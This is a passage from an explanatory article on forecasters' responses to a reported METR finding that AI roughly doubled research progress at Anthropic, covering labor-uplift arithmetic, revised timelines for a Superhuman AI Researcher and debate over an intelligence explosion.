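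There is also a dispute about whether progress sped up steadily or jumped once. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. That is hard to maintain given the unreleased models' scores, which continue the steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. The reader also noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year. They may be versions of the same models, in which case they add less independent evidence than they seem to.

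If dprkay is right, the lasting acceleration is about 1.6 rather than 1.9. That is still fast, and dprkay expected Anthropic's use of Mythos in its own research to be part of the cause.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

Cotra's calculation that a doubling of overall progress requires roughly a tenfold labor uplift has three steps.

Better algorithms are only one source of AI progress. Suppose AI normally advances by three steps a year, two from algorithms and one from larger training runs. If it now advances by six steps and training runs still supply one, algorithms have to supply five, 2.5 times as many as before. If algorithms and training runs normally contribute equally, the same doubling requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra widened the range to between two and three times, because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it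 comes from AI.

To convert the speedup in algorithmic progress into an increase in labor, Cotra gave labor and experiments equal weight, which makes the pace of research the square root of their product. If AI doesn't increase the capacity for experiments, a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.

The last step accounts for easy discoveries running out. If each year's progress used to take twice as much research effort as the year before, a company that makes two years' progress in one needs four times as much effort by the end of that year. Anthropic's workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra estimated that after several months at this pace, the uplift needed would be perhaps a factor of 10.

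Cotra illustrates that figure with a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside, so everything they do, including thinking and reading, is ten times as fast. Giving every researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, because a team of ten rarely achieves ten times as much as one person. Anthropic probably could not have matched that speedup by hiring any number of people.

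The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table shows the first two steps applied to the range METR considered plausible, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration. The lower figure in each cell applies if algorithms supply two-thirds of normal progress, and the higher figure applies if they supply half.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Labor uplift needed |
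|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

The staff's own figure of about 12 was the average answer in informal October polls on Slack, where people voted with emoji. Cotra found it close to her own figure, but her calculation could have produced anything from 2 to 25, so it would have been close to a wide range of answers. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people had given them little thought.

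Better surveys suggest that people report larger gains in speed than in value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same proportions held at Anthropic, a twelvefold gain in speed would mean about 6 to 8 times as much value. This conversion is crude because it applies one group's answers to another, but the result is still compatible with a doubling of progress.

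One estimate doesn't depend on asking people how productive they feel. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If that code was as good and as concise as the old code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output by the second quarter of 2026. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain. Kwa's result is a lower bound of about 2 for the spring, so it can't confirm a figure of 10 for the autumn, but it suggests that the lowest row of the table is closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

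### How the AI Futures Project used the estimate

METR's doubling partly reflects causes other than AI, so the AI Futures Project first had to estimate AI's share. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed would give a 1.8x speedup. Taking 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.74x, close to the 1.7x the project adopted.

Even Kokotajlo's version of its forecasting model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this below 4%. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, largely because of METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all moved to 2027 as the likely year, with a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

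They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, keeping only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
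| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the most elaborate method. That date warrants caution because, when fewer than 4% of a model's simulations match what happened, those that do are unusual in other ways and may have the right acceleration for the wrong reasons. When the project also required them to match an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because that figure implied slower growth since the spring than most of the surviving simulations had.

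The trend in research taste is more persuasive because it relies on fewer assumptions. If progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation, the trend still reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's faster progress could accept that forecast, provided the faster pace lasts.

A forecaster can also doubt an observation this surprising. Suppose they begin with a 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress at least 1.7 times, and think METR would announce a doubling 60% of the time if that were true and 5% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule their new probability is 33%, so they should still think METR is probably wrong. Someone who began at 20% would end at 75%. Apart from the 4%, the inputs to this example are invented. How far a forecaster should update depends on how much they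 should have trusted the old model.

The AI Futures Project decided that its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion about why. It had some evidence for this besides METR's finding. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before his article. METR's finding didn't surprise him, and he made only minor changes to his views. In his opinion, people inside the companies had long said that their private information pointed to short timelines, and forecasters should have listened.

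Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the low end of METR's range is right, with an overall pace of 1.3 times and 80% of the increase due to AI, the AI-driven speedup is 1.24 times. That would be within Greenblatt's forecast, and the case for moving to 2027 would be much weaker.

### Short timelines without runaway progress

Faster progress now does not necessarily mean that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), whose older compute model had originally pointed to 2040, found strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research, because AI was already better at research than he had realized and was improving faster. But he moved only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion once the research is automated.

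An explosion would need a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labor, the labor produces more research, and the research makes AI more capable. Davidson now thinks improvements in AI add far more labor than he used to think. His view of how much research that labor produces has changed less. A doubling of progress without faster growth in compute rules out the view that compute already limits research so tightly that extra labor is nearly useless, but it doesn't rule out compute becoming a limit somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible.

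METR found no bottleneck that would soon halt the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is unfortunate because forecasts beyond 2027 probably depend on that part most. METR also reported that AI can't yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

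Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is, and says the evidence does not yet settle whether one will happen. Even without an explosion, he expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### One company and gradable tasks

METR measured progress on tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. Training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction. In tests later in November, METR found that models were weak at this kind of work. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised and welcomed the move toward more creative tests.

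This objection weakens some forecasts more than others. Much of the work at an AI developer is well specified, and a researcher who can test ten ideas in the time it used to take to test one may need less skill at picking the right one. So a doubling on gradable tasks is fairly good evidence that the Automated Coder is close. It is weaker evidence that a Superhuman AI Researcher is close, because that system has to choose good questions, and weaker still for AI that outperforms top doctors and lawyers. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can do the research to acquire the other skills quickly, but METR's data provide no evidence on whether it will.

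Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all moved toward earlier dates in the same week, and all were responding to METR. They also talk to one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with her calculation, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on it. The AI Futures Project's other methods use different data, such as staff reports and the figures on automated work, but those data also come from Anthropic. For revising a forecast, all of this is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

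A similar examination of OpenAI would provide a second case. Altman said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI already had its speedup in 2024, and evaluators should find no second one in 2026. If AI assistance is driving progress at Anthropic, OpenAI's models should also be improving much faster than a year ago, because its researchers have comparable agents.
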